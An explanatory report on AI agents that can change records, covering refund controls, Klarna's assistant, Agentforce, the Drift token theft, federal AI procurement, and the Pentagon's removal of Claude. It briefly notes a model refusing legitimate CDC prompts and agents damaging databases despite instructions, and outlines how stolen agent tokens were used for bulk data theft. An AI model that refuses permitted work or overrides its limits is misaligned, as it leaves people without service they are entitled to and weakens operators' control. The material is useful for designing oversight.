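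## Agents that change customer accounts and records

A shopper's own agent can reach only the accounts she has connected to it. If she wants a refund for sneakers it bought, she may talk to the shop's agent, which works on a database of every customer's address, orders and payments.

Many service bots only answer questions, by searching the help pages or looking up a delivery date, and pass everything else to an employee. Others can issue refunds, change addresses, reset logins or cancel contracts, which means they have write access to customers' accounts. Some of these actions can do far more damage than others. A mistaken refund costs the company a known amount, but a wrong address can send a replacement bank card to a thief. If an insurer's bot cancels the wrong policy, the customer may not learn that they are uninsured until after a fire. A login reset is the most far-reaching action,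 because whoever receives the new password can do everything the customer can. Although it looks like clerical work, it belongs to the highest of the five levels of access, granting access to others.

The cosmetics company L'Oréal keeps a person in charge of at least one such change, issuing discount codes. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), shoppers at the company's YSL Beauty and Kiehl's brands can get answers and track orders through an AI tool, but a human adviser issues the codes. The adviser now does this by typing a prompt, instead of clicking through about 15 screens over 10 minutes.

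A chatbot can cost a company money even if it can't change customer accounts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking, which contradicted the airline's policy. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer rather than a change to an account. But a company would probably find it even harder to deny responsibility for a refund or cancellation that its own systems had carried out.

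### Inside a refund

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's agent that a €60 kettle arrived broken. She has signed in, so the shop's software can identify her account. When the agent requests her recent orders, a program between the agent and the database adds her customer number to the request. If the model supplied that number instead, a customer might get it to retrieve someone else's orders.

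The database returns the order, which shows that the kettle arrived nine days ago and the customer paid by card. The agent asks for a photograph, reads the returns policy and produces a tool call with the order number, item, amount and reason.

A separate refund program then applies the shop's rules. It might check that the order belongs to this customer, that it was delivered within the last 30 days, and that this refund and any earlier ones don't exceed what she paid. It might hold refunds above, say, €100 until an employee approves them. If the request passes, the program instructs the payment processor to return €60 to the original card, marks the kettle as refunded and logs which agent made the request. The mark also prevents a second payment if the connection fails and the agent repeats its request.

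The €100 limit caps each refund but not the total. An agent that wrongly grants 3,000 refunds of €60 in a day gives away €180,000 without reaching the limit on any of them. The shop therefore also needs a daily limit for all refunds together, and probably one for each customer.

These limits belong in the refund program rather than in the model's instructions, since instructions failed to protect Lemkin's and PocketOS's databases. Relying on instructions is also riskier in customer service, because a programmer usually wants her agent to do its job properly, while a customer may be trying to cheat the company and can try a hundred versions of her story with almost no effort. Although the customer takes part in the whole conversation, she can't act as the company's human in the loop because she is the one asking for the money.

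### What Klarna's assistant may do

Klarna is a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the bank's customer service chats. According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time service workers, and customers resolved their requests in under two minutes instead of eleven.

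Klarna's press release, published in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, lists refunds, returns, cancellations, disputes and invoice errors among the queries the assistant handles. LangChain (2025), which supplies software for it, mentions payments, refunds and "other payment escalations". Neither description makes clear what the assistant is authorized to do. It could "handle" a refund by paying it, by filing a request for someone else to decide, or by explaining where to click, which needs no write access.

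According to Klarna's documentation, customers who report a return to the bank must first confirm that they are following the merchant's return policy, will send the goods back by a certain date and have informed the merchant. They then select the items and enter details such as the tracking number and carrier. At Home, a retailer that accepts Klarna, tells its customers that reporting a return pauses their statement, and that the refund follows once the retailer has processed the return.

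Under this procedure, Klarna pauses the bill, and the customer gets her money back only after the retailer has acted. An assistant that could only report returns would have modest power, and its actions would be easy to reverse. But Klarna may have given its assistant wider powers. The customer support passage in Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes an assistant for "a variety of tasks", available in more than 25 markets and over 35 languages. The passage doesn't specify which changes the assistant can make to an account or up to what amount.

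That omission is significant for a bank of Klarna's size. It had 122 million active customers in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026). Elliott Advocacy, a consumer organization, tells Klarna customers that most first contacts go through the AI assistant.

### How much work it does

In mid-2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the assistant handled about 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people, according to OODA Loop. At launch, Klarna had equated 2.3 million conversations with the work of 700 people. That is about 3,300 conversations per worker in 2024, compared with about 1,600 errands per worker in 2025. An errand may take more than one conversation, the assistant may have moved on to longer cases, or Klarna may have changed its calculation. LangChain's February 2025 figure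 of 2.5 million conversations "to date" doesn't help explain the difference, because the assistant had handled almost that many in its first month and the figure was probably out of date.

By the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time workers and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Spending could rise despite the savings because Klarna also had 32% more active users. The cost per user fell from about 49 cents to 44 cents, though the assistant may not account for the whole decrease. The number of workers replaced is Klarna's own estimate, and the bank had a reason to present a high one because it first sold shares to the public that September.

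### Why Klarna hired people again

In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* links the decision to reports of poor service and dissatisfied customers. Klarna looked for remote workers among students, people in rural areas and its own enthusiastic users. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna's AI assistant struggled with complicated questions. Klarna maintained that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with its staff.

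Siemiatkowski has since admitted that Klarna "focused too much on cost", according to CX Foundation (2026). He described a two-tier service in which AI does the basic work and people look after VIP customers. Some of these workers are Klarna customers who log on when they want to earn money, much as Uber drivers do.

The hiring was less of a reversal than many headlines implied. Siemiatkowski's estimate of the assistant's workload rose from the equivalent of 800 workers to 853 after the hiring began, so Klarna seems to have added people for harder cases and left the routine ones to the assistant. At a London conference in June 2025, he promised customers a "human connection" and also credited AI with lowering the cost of support, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*.

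Some of the decisions Klarna assigns to people require considerable judgment. The policy on vulnerable customers in its annual report lets staff offer a payment holiday or repayment plan, waive fees or write off a balance. Klarna trains employees to notice signs of illness, bereavement or money trouble and to use their discretion. It could use a database rule to check whether 30 days have passed since a delivery, but not to decide whether a widow should still owe €400. Customers can ask for a human or request a callback if the assistant can't resolve the issue, but someone in distress may not think to do so and may not reach the staff who could help.

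Klarna's experience also suggests that an agent can be hard to remove even if its permissions are easy to revoke. An administrator could presumably disable the assistant's access in minutes, but Klarna estimates that it would then need about 850 people to do the assistant's work. Leggett points out that Klarna had laid off service workers who knew the company well. Using its own customers as service workers may shorten the gap, but they would also need training and access to accounts.

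In November 2026 Klarna opened another assistant, for shopping, bookings and returns, to a small group of users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). It works through WhatsApp and iMessage and can buy products for the user, according to Klarna's announcement, *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). This assistant acts for the shopper, including in dealings with other companies, so its purchases raise the same questions as those of Muse or Dots.

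### Agentforce in other companies' records

Many companies keep their contacts, sales and support cases in Salesforce's database, and its product Agentforce lets them put agents to work directly in those records. In the design that Salesforce introduced in 2024, an agent that talks to customers runs as its own Salesforce user. An administrator chooses what that user can read and edit, much as she would for a new employee. An agent for employees has the permissions of whoever is using it. Agentforce may therefore be able to change orders at one company but only look them up at another.

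Salesforce's *The Agentic Enterprise Index* measures how companies used the vendor's own agents in the first half of 2025. The average company's number of agents grew by 119% in those six months, and customer service was the leading use. Service conversations led by an agent grew by 2,199%, or about 23-fold, but Salesforce gives no starting number, so the actual volume is unknown. The index covers only companies that had agents in production in every month of the period, which excludes any that tried them and stopped using them.

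The index also ranks the agents' most common actions. Looking up records came first, creating a service case fifth, creating and updating records sixth, and finding and booking reservations tenth. Writing to customer records was evidently an ordinary use of the product by mid-2025. But "updating a record" can mean anything from adding a note about a call to changing where a company sends its bills, and the ranking doesn't show how often each action occurred or whether anyone approved it.

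Agents handed 22% of cases to a person in the first quarter and 32% in the second. Salesforce argues that agents were getting better at recognizing when a customer needs a person. Companies may equally have given agents harder work, or more customers may have asked for a human. If conversations grew by 70% a month, the average company had nearly five times as many in the second quarter as in the first, and its staff would have received about seven times as many handovers. Some of those customers would have contacted staff anyway, so not all of this would be extra work, but demand for staff can grow even while agents' conversations are growing fast.

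### The theft of Drift's tokens

Companies also connect outside products to their Salesforce databases. Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave it access to its customers' databases. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to access customers' databases.

Google's threat researchers describe the attack in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in companies' databases and exported large volumes of data. The user records included names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles. The attacker then searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service, any of which could give access to other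 systems.

Google's researchers describe an attacker copying data and mention no changes to customer records. The attacker deleted its query jobs, but the logs survived, so companies could still check for signs of what it had taken. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* is consistent with that figure, but neither figure measures how much each organization lost.

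On 20 August, twelve days after the first known attack, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Central control let the two companies cut off access to hundreds of databases without waiting for each customer to act. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. According to the security vendor Field Effect, it later disabled every Salesloft integration.

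It also left other grants in place. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had stolen tokens for a separate Drift Email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked these tokens and switched off the connection. Larsen and colleagues then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. The customers also had to find and replace any passwords or keys in the exported records, since revoking Drift's token does not disable a copied AWS key.

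The attacker used access that companies had granted so that Drift's agent could do its job, and nothing in Google's account suggests that the agent's language model misbehaved. Anyone who holds the agent's access token can keep using it after a website chat ends. An older connector without AI would have exposed the same data, but agents may make such thefts worse because they are more useful when they can read more, which gives companies a reason to connect them to many systems.

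A limit on how many records the agent could read, like the shop's daily limit on refunds, could have reduced the loss. One of the queries that Google published was for up to 10,000 support cases. An agent chatting with one visitor should rarely need more than a handful, so a company could cap the number it reads per hour without disrupting its work. If the product also copies records in bulk, the company could give that job a separate credential and restrict it to certain hours and servers.

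## Government contracts and civilian agency workflows

Salesloft and Salesforce could shut Drift out of hundreds of databases at once because they controlled its tokens centrally. The US government has similar central control over the AI that its agencies buy. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, negotiates prices with AI companies, and agencies then order on those terms. One agreement can make a product available to millions of employees, and GSA can drop a supplier from its catalog in a day. Each agency's setup determines what the product may change in the agency's records, but far less is public about these setups than about prices.

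### Three products for a dollar or less

GSA runs OneGov, a program for buying common software as a single customer. In August 2025, GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated prices, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. GSA (2025) then announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency. Claude followed at $1 for each participating agency in all three branches of government, for up to a year, according to GSA. Gemini cost $0.47 per agency, and GSA said federal workers would be able to use it to create their own AI agents.

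Sources differ on the pricing unit. GSA's *OneGov IT*, an overview from before the renewals, listed ChatGPT at $1 per user, and *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gave the same unit for Claude. Either price was nominal. Covering a million employees for a year would have cost $1 million at $1 per user, compared with $180 million at the $15 monthly license fee that OpenAI has since waived for government.

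The ChatGPT price included unlimited use of advanced models for only 60 days, and the reseller Carahsoft sold credit packages for further use. Carahsoft originally told buyers that the Claude offer and their access to Claude would both end after 10 August 2026. An agency that joined in May would have had about three months at that price if GSA and Anthropic had not extended the deal.

### Availability and use

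In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products. She said the orders had brought the technology, "or availability", to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. That averages about 28,000 people per order. Because the total includes availability, an agency that orders for its whole workforce adds everyone in it, including those who never log in. It is also unclear from Smeltzer's remark whether an employee with both ChatGPT and Claude counts once or twice.

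Potomac Officers Club's *OneGov Has Surpassed $1.4B in AI Savings* nevertheless reported "3.4 million users". OpenAI's figures are ambiguous in the same way. A spokesperson told FedScoop in August that the company had over 1 million users in federal, state and local government. A month later OpenAI said over 1 million government employees had access, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Unless nearly everyone with access uses ChatGPT, one of these descriptions is imprecise. OpenAI also said its new agreement would expand access to about 23 million people, a figure that counts everyone who may be given the product.

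Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) comes closer to measuring use, reporting that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude. It also reports that weekly users of Claude's government version have grown about eightfold since February, and usage at federal civilian agencies about 20-fold in a year. Anthropic gives no starting numbers. Usage at civilian agencies probably grew from a low base, because the one-year comparison begins before the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) opened Claude to all its workers in December 2025.

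### Claude's removal and return

Civilian agencies can buy and use Claude again. On 27 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. GSA announced the same day that it was removing Claude from its catalog and from USAi, a platform where agencies can test models from several suppliers. A court suspended the order on 26 March, and GSA restored Claude to both.

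Employees who had lost access to Claude began to hear that they could log back in (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*). On 6 April the government told the court that it had restored access to Anthropic's products across its systems, according to Mondaq. A final ruling in August made the block on the order permanent (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

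The March order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) allowed agencies to use Claude again but did not require them to. It left them free to take any lawful action that had been available to them in February. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, had already started moving its chatbot Elsa from Claude to Gemini after the president's order, according to *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026).

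### Tillipman's warning

Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that the low prices would weaken the government's bargaining position later. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote, as quoted by FedScoop. When a product costs a dollar, an agency has little reason to plan for what it will cost over several years. Employees then store projects in it and arrange their work around it. By the time the promotion ends, changing suppliers means disrupting that work as well as paying for another license. The supplier knows this and can charge more.

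Federal purchasing rules define "buying-in" as making an offer below the supplier's expected costs in the hope of recovering the loss through later changes or overpriced follow-on contracts. The OneGov prices were far below normal rates, but that alone doesn't prove that the companies planned to overcharge later. They may also have wanted the publicity, or evidence of how government employees use their products.

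Tillipman distinguishes technical lock-in, where data or software will not work with a rival's product, from lock-in through habit, and thinks the deals may not produce much of the technical kind. At a webinar in August, she said most people stay with what they have because switching is "such a pain", and she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account. Withdrawing a popular tool can also lead people to keep using it secretly. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organization had not approved.

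Some agencies may face technical lock-in as well. Potomac Officers Club reports that the Department of Transportation announced a move to Google Workspace, which includes Gemini, for more than 50,000 employees. A department whose email and documents are in Workspace can still switch to another AI model, but the new supplier would need access to those files, which Google's product already has.

### GSA's answer

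GSA says agencies used to negotiate separately for the same software and often paid different prices for it. Heather Stier, an adviser at GSA, told a conference panel in December 2025 that this fragmentation "drives up costs, slows modernization, and makes it hard to manage risks", according to FedScoop. GSA argues that a single buyer representing more than $100 billion in annual federal IT spending can get better terms. Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's purchasing service, adds that agencies wanted to try AI tools before committing to a lengthy acquisition.

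By September 2026, GSA put OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion. It attributed about $1.4 billion of that to AI agreements covering roughly 3.5 million employees, which works out to about $400 per employee with access. GSA's announcement did not explain how it calculated the savings. If it compared the nominal price agencies paid with the normal price of a license for each employee, much of the saving is money that agencies would never have spent, because few departments would have paid full price to give everyone a chatbot.

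GSA has publicly denied that the contracts lock agencies in, saying that agencies remain free to choose other products and must still obtain quotes under the normal ordering rules. This doesn't address Tillipman's objection, which is that agencies will find leaving too troublesome, not that the contracts forbid it.

### What the renewals show

The three deals have since diverged. GSA's price list, GSA's *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the label GSA now uses for AI), gave these terms on 25 November 2026:

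| Product | Original price | What followed | Current terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | New agreement from 1 October 2026 | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | Extension to 31 October, then a new agreement | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Extensions in September and November | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

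Suppliers charge by the number of tokens processed, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's agreement lasts 27 months and has no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic also requires no minimum purchase. Both agreements extend the discount to state, local and tribal governments. Google's deal now expires on 28 February 2027, and Google has not announced a replacement, according to Will (2026) in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

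Tillipman was right that the real cost would come later. If a department's 50,000 employees each use $10 worth of ChatGPT tokens a month at the normal price, the department would pay $3 million a year with the 50% discount for something that had cost it a dollar. Anthropic announced an estimated $1 billion in savings from its new agreement. If that is 40% of the normal price, the estimate implies that governments will pay Anthropic about $1.5 billion.

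Still, the price was bound to rise from $1, so the increase alone doesn't show that the suppliers exploited a dependent customer. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he didn't expect renewals at $1. The better test is whether agencies paid more than a new customer with no established habits would have. A 40 or 50% discount looks good by that standard, but large private customers also negotiate discounts, and without their prices it is hard to know how much of the government's discount came from its size.

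Some of the new terms would strengthen the government's position. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, that the parties will assess progress after one year, and that the agreement includes "most-favored pricing protections". Such protections normally entitle a customer to a price at least as good as other customers get, but they wouldn't prevent OpenAI from raising its prices for everybody. Bot Mutiny worked from GSA's summary without having read the agreement, and found the percentage discount in the documents but no price per token.

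Paying by use also makes it easier for an agency to leave, because it can stop buying tokens without wasting a license, but it makes the bill less predictable. Wilkinson cites warnings from the research firms Gartner and Forrester that these costs are hard to forecast, partly because a few heavy users can account for much of the spending. The problem should grow as agencies move from chatbots to agents. An employee who asks a chatbot a question uses tokens once, but an agent may reread the same file and its own earlier steps dozens of times before it finishes a task. Scheduled agents also use tokens when nobody is at work. OpenAI promises agencies spending controls and usage estimates, and GSA advises them to set limits.

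Agencies unhappy with OpenAI's or Anthropic's prices also have cheap alternatives for now. Gemini still costs $0.47 per agency, and GSA's list has xAI's Grok at $0.42 and Perplexity at $0.25 until March 2027. These offers will end within weeks of one another in early 2027, so that period will test the government's bargaining power more than autumn 2026 did.

### HHS's no-bid award

In October 2026 HHS announced that it intended to buy Claude services from Anthropic without an open competition, so that it could keep using them while it prepared a competitive purchase. According to Alder's report, the department argued that Claude was the only tool that could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarization, data-analysis workflows, application access and administrative controls.

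Tillipman told Alder that the HHS notice appeared to be an admission of dependence. The needs it describes are fairly general, and other suppliers' chatbots can also draft and summarize. HHS's stated reason for choosing Claude was "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", which amounts to choosing it because the department already has it.

HHS had a practical reason to act, however. When it published the notice on 19 October, Anthropic's discounted deal was due to end in twelve days and nobody had announced a new one. HHS plans to replace the temporary award with an agreement covering several suppliers. If it holds the competition for that agreement soon and other companies win a real share of the work, the dependence will have lasted only a few months, but Tillipman's reading will look much stronger if HHS keeps extending the award.

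The FDA's experience with Elsa is the best evidence against strong lock-in, because the FDA belongs to the same department and began replacing the same model. The difference may lie in how employees reach the model. Elsa is the FDA's own chatbot, so the agency can change the model behind it while employees keep the same screen. Employees who use Claude directly have their projects in Anthropic's product and are used to working there. An agency that puts its own software between employees and the model can therefore bargain harder, although it has to pay for that software. USAi is a shared version of such software. It was free in February, and GSA now charges a platform fee plus the cost of usage.

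GSA has also drafted an AI contract clause that covers exit rights and dependence on suppliers. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) agrees that these are real gaps but argues that the clause covers too much at once, combining buyer protections with sourcing rules and politically motivated conditions.

### When an agent changes a government record

An agency can buy all of these products without letting any of them change a record. Suppose a woman who receives a housing benefit writes to say she has a new job. An agent reads her letter, finds the wage and drafts a change to her file. A caseworker checks the draft against the letter and approves the change by saving it, and another program then recalculates the benefit. If the agent saves the change itself, the woman's payment may fall before anyone notices that it mistook a monthly wage for a weekly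 one. She can't get the benefit elsewhere, and may have to appeal while her rent is due.

Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which are a better source than license counts because they list particular tasks. HHS's inventory for 2025 includes uses of Claude, according to Alder. But a term like "summarization" doesn't show what the AI is permitted to do, or whether the result goes to an employee or straight into a file. The term "application access" in HHS's October notice is similarly unclear. It could mean that employees can open Claude, or that Claude can open the department's other software, which might let it change records there.

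With a chatbot such as the FDA's Elsa, it is fairly clear who makes the decision. If a drug reviewer asks Elsa to summarize a safety study, the reviewer decides what to put in the agency's assessment, and Elsa needs no write access to the drug's file. The summary can still influence the assessment, as the agent's preferences influenced the analysts in Anthropic's experiment.

The company CORAS sells agencies an agent called GARY that takes over analysis, reporting and paperwork. It became available through OneGov in July 2026 at discounts of up to 80%. GSA's promotional announcement includes a description of GARY working "under human-authored rules, with a person approving every result". If the result is a report, the person approves it before anyone relies on it. But if GARY updates records along the way, a person who approves only the final result may be approving changes that have already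 taken effect.

According to Anthropic's announcement, a federal security team used Claude Mythos to find and patch a flaw that could have let an attacker take over a critical production system. The work took about two days, and human testers had missed the flaw a month earlier. The announcement also describes a security specialist at another major agency who found and patched bugs in critical financial systems. People directed the work in both cases, but Anthropic doesn't describe who approved the patches or whether Claude could install them itself. If an engineer has to copy Claude's fix into the system, the engineer decides whether to install it, but that may not be true if Claude has a credential for the system.

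Google's products could spread agents more widely, because the original OneGov deal let employees build their own. In October 2026 the company introduced an agent product for government services (Will, 2026, *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*). It was still in preview for federal, state and local governments in November. If many employees build agents under their own accounts, an agency could end up with thousands of small automated workflows, each with its maker's access. The agency would then need an up-to-date register of its agents, which only 21% of organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey kept.

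### Utah and a British department

The state of Utah tested Claude Code, a coding agent, with 34 developers in ten state agencies for four weeks. According to Anthropic, 80% of them had it working within 30 minutes, and by the end 71% reported saving at least 20 hours.

That would be about 24 developers saving at least five hours a week, an eighth of a 40-hour week. The developers estimated the savings, and Anthropic, which sells the product, mentions no comparison group. Developers may also remember the hours they saved writing code more easily than the hours they later spent correcting it. The decision to accept code normally comes at the merge, but Anthropic's summary doesn't include Utah's review rules.

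Anthropic's other state examples involve tasks that need different levels of access. One IT director used Claude Code to document 12 old code repositories, map 467 database tables and flag 27 risks, which requires only read access. A developer in a state IT department moved nearly 900 functions to a new framework in two days, a job planned to take a month. That job changed the software itself, and a mistake could affect every service that relies on those functions.

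In the UK, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs uses AWS's operations agent to investigate connection faults, and the department's engineers decide on the repair. The agent needs permission to read logs and settings in more than 130 cloud accounts, and AWS now lets customers allow it to make approved changes too. A ministry could give chatbots to 50,000 employees without granting the chatbots that much access to its systems. AWS has published no trial results for the department, so the example is better evidence of the agent's access than of its benefits.

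## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

Federal civilian agencies lost access to Claude at the end of February 2026 and regained it by early April. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent about seven months removing it, partly during a war with Iran. This removal has the fullest public record of any attempt to remove an AI model that an institution relied on, because Anthropic fought it in two courts and the lawsuits exposed internal memos and emails.

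### What Claude did on classified networks

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, also describes an 18-month vetting, which led to a Top Secret facility clearance for Anthropic, and a two-year agreement from July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be on the Pentagon's classified networks.

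Claude's best-known use was in the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that helps the military analyze intelligence and choose targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Maven gives troops a single picture of the intelligence from many sensors. The military mainly used Claude to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarize them, according to a source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

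In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, describes the Pentagon's deployment of Claude as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent. Claude ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places. It could read and propose, the two lowest of the five levels of access, but had no connection to "effectors", the systems that launch weapons or otherwise act on the world.

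Futurism, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven, with Claude built in, produced precise coordinates for missile strikes in Iran and ranked them by importance. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a person still in the loop. That pace limits how much a person can check. If ten officers shared a thousand targets over a twelve-hour shift, each target would get about seven minutes of one officer's time. Neither Futurism's report nor Montgomery's account separates Claude's contribution from that of Maven's other software.

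Anthropic had little control over Claude after delivering it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the safeguard could not block anything. The limits on how the military could use Claude existed only in the contract. Unlike Salesloft, which could revoke Drift's tokens, Anthropic had nothing to revoke, so only the department and its contractors could remove Claude.

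### The dispute

The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for using AI in unclassified work, and the department demanded a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The department argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations.

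Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also feared that Claude might fail during an operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the military used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a guardrail or a refusal could put troops at risk in the next such raid. Before the ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the department that the company did not object to the use in question.

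Part of Michael's worry remains even without a remote switch, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But any supplier's model might do the same, and the department and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it.

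On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to blacklist the company or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

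### Four deadlines and the pace of removal

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent senior commanders the removal order. It covered all the department's systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. It also required contractors to stop using Anthropic's products on defense work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative.

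Accounts of the removal give different deadlines because officials set several. Most of the dates come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |
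| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors, 9 July | 54 days | 1 September |

The second memo set the deadline for the whole department. The laboratory chose an earlier date for its own contractors to leave time for paperwork. MeriTalk attributes the 29 September deadline to the president's directive, but a six-month period from his announcement would have ended in August.

Davies's two memos are almost identical, except that the second no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". On 26 March Lin had issued a preliminary order suspending one of Hegseth's designations, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California delayed its effect until 2 April. Judging by the timing, the department probably wanted a removal order that didn't depend on the suspended designation. Lin had left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means, so a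 memo that only ordered a change was easier to defend.

In June, Michael said that the department had completed roughly two-thirds of the move. On 10 September, he put the figure at "about 90%" and promised to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Early in October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The article also appeared on BBC News Mundo as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

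These percentages are hard to interpret because Michael could have been counting systems, contracts, users or the volume of work, and he may not have counted the same thing both times. If 90% of the systems had moved but the remaining 10% included the busiest ones, most of the work might still have run on Claude.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which different courts handle. On 27 August, Lin ruled on the designation under the first, a 2010 law covering the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation took effect. She struck down the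 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The ruling did not restore Claude to the Pentagon. The department could still choose another supplier, and the designation under the second law was still in force. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had refused to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

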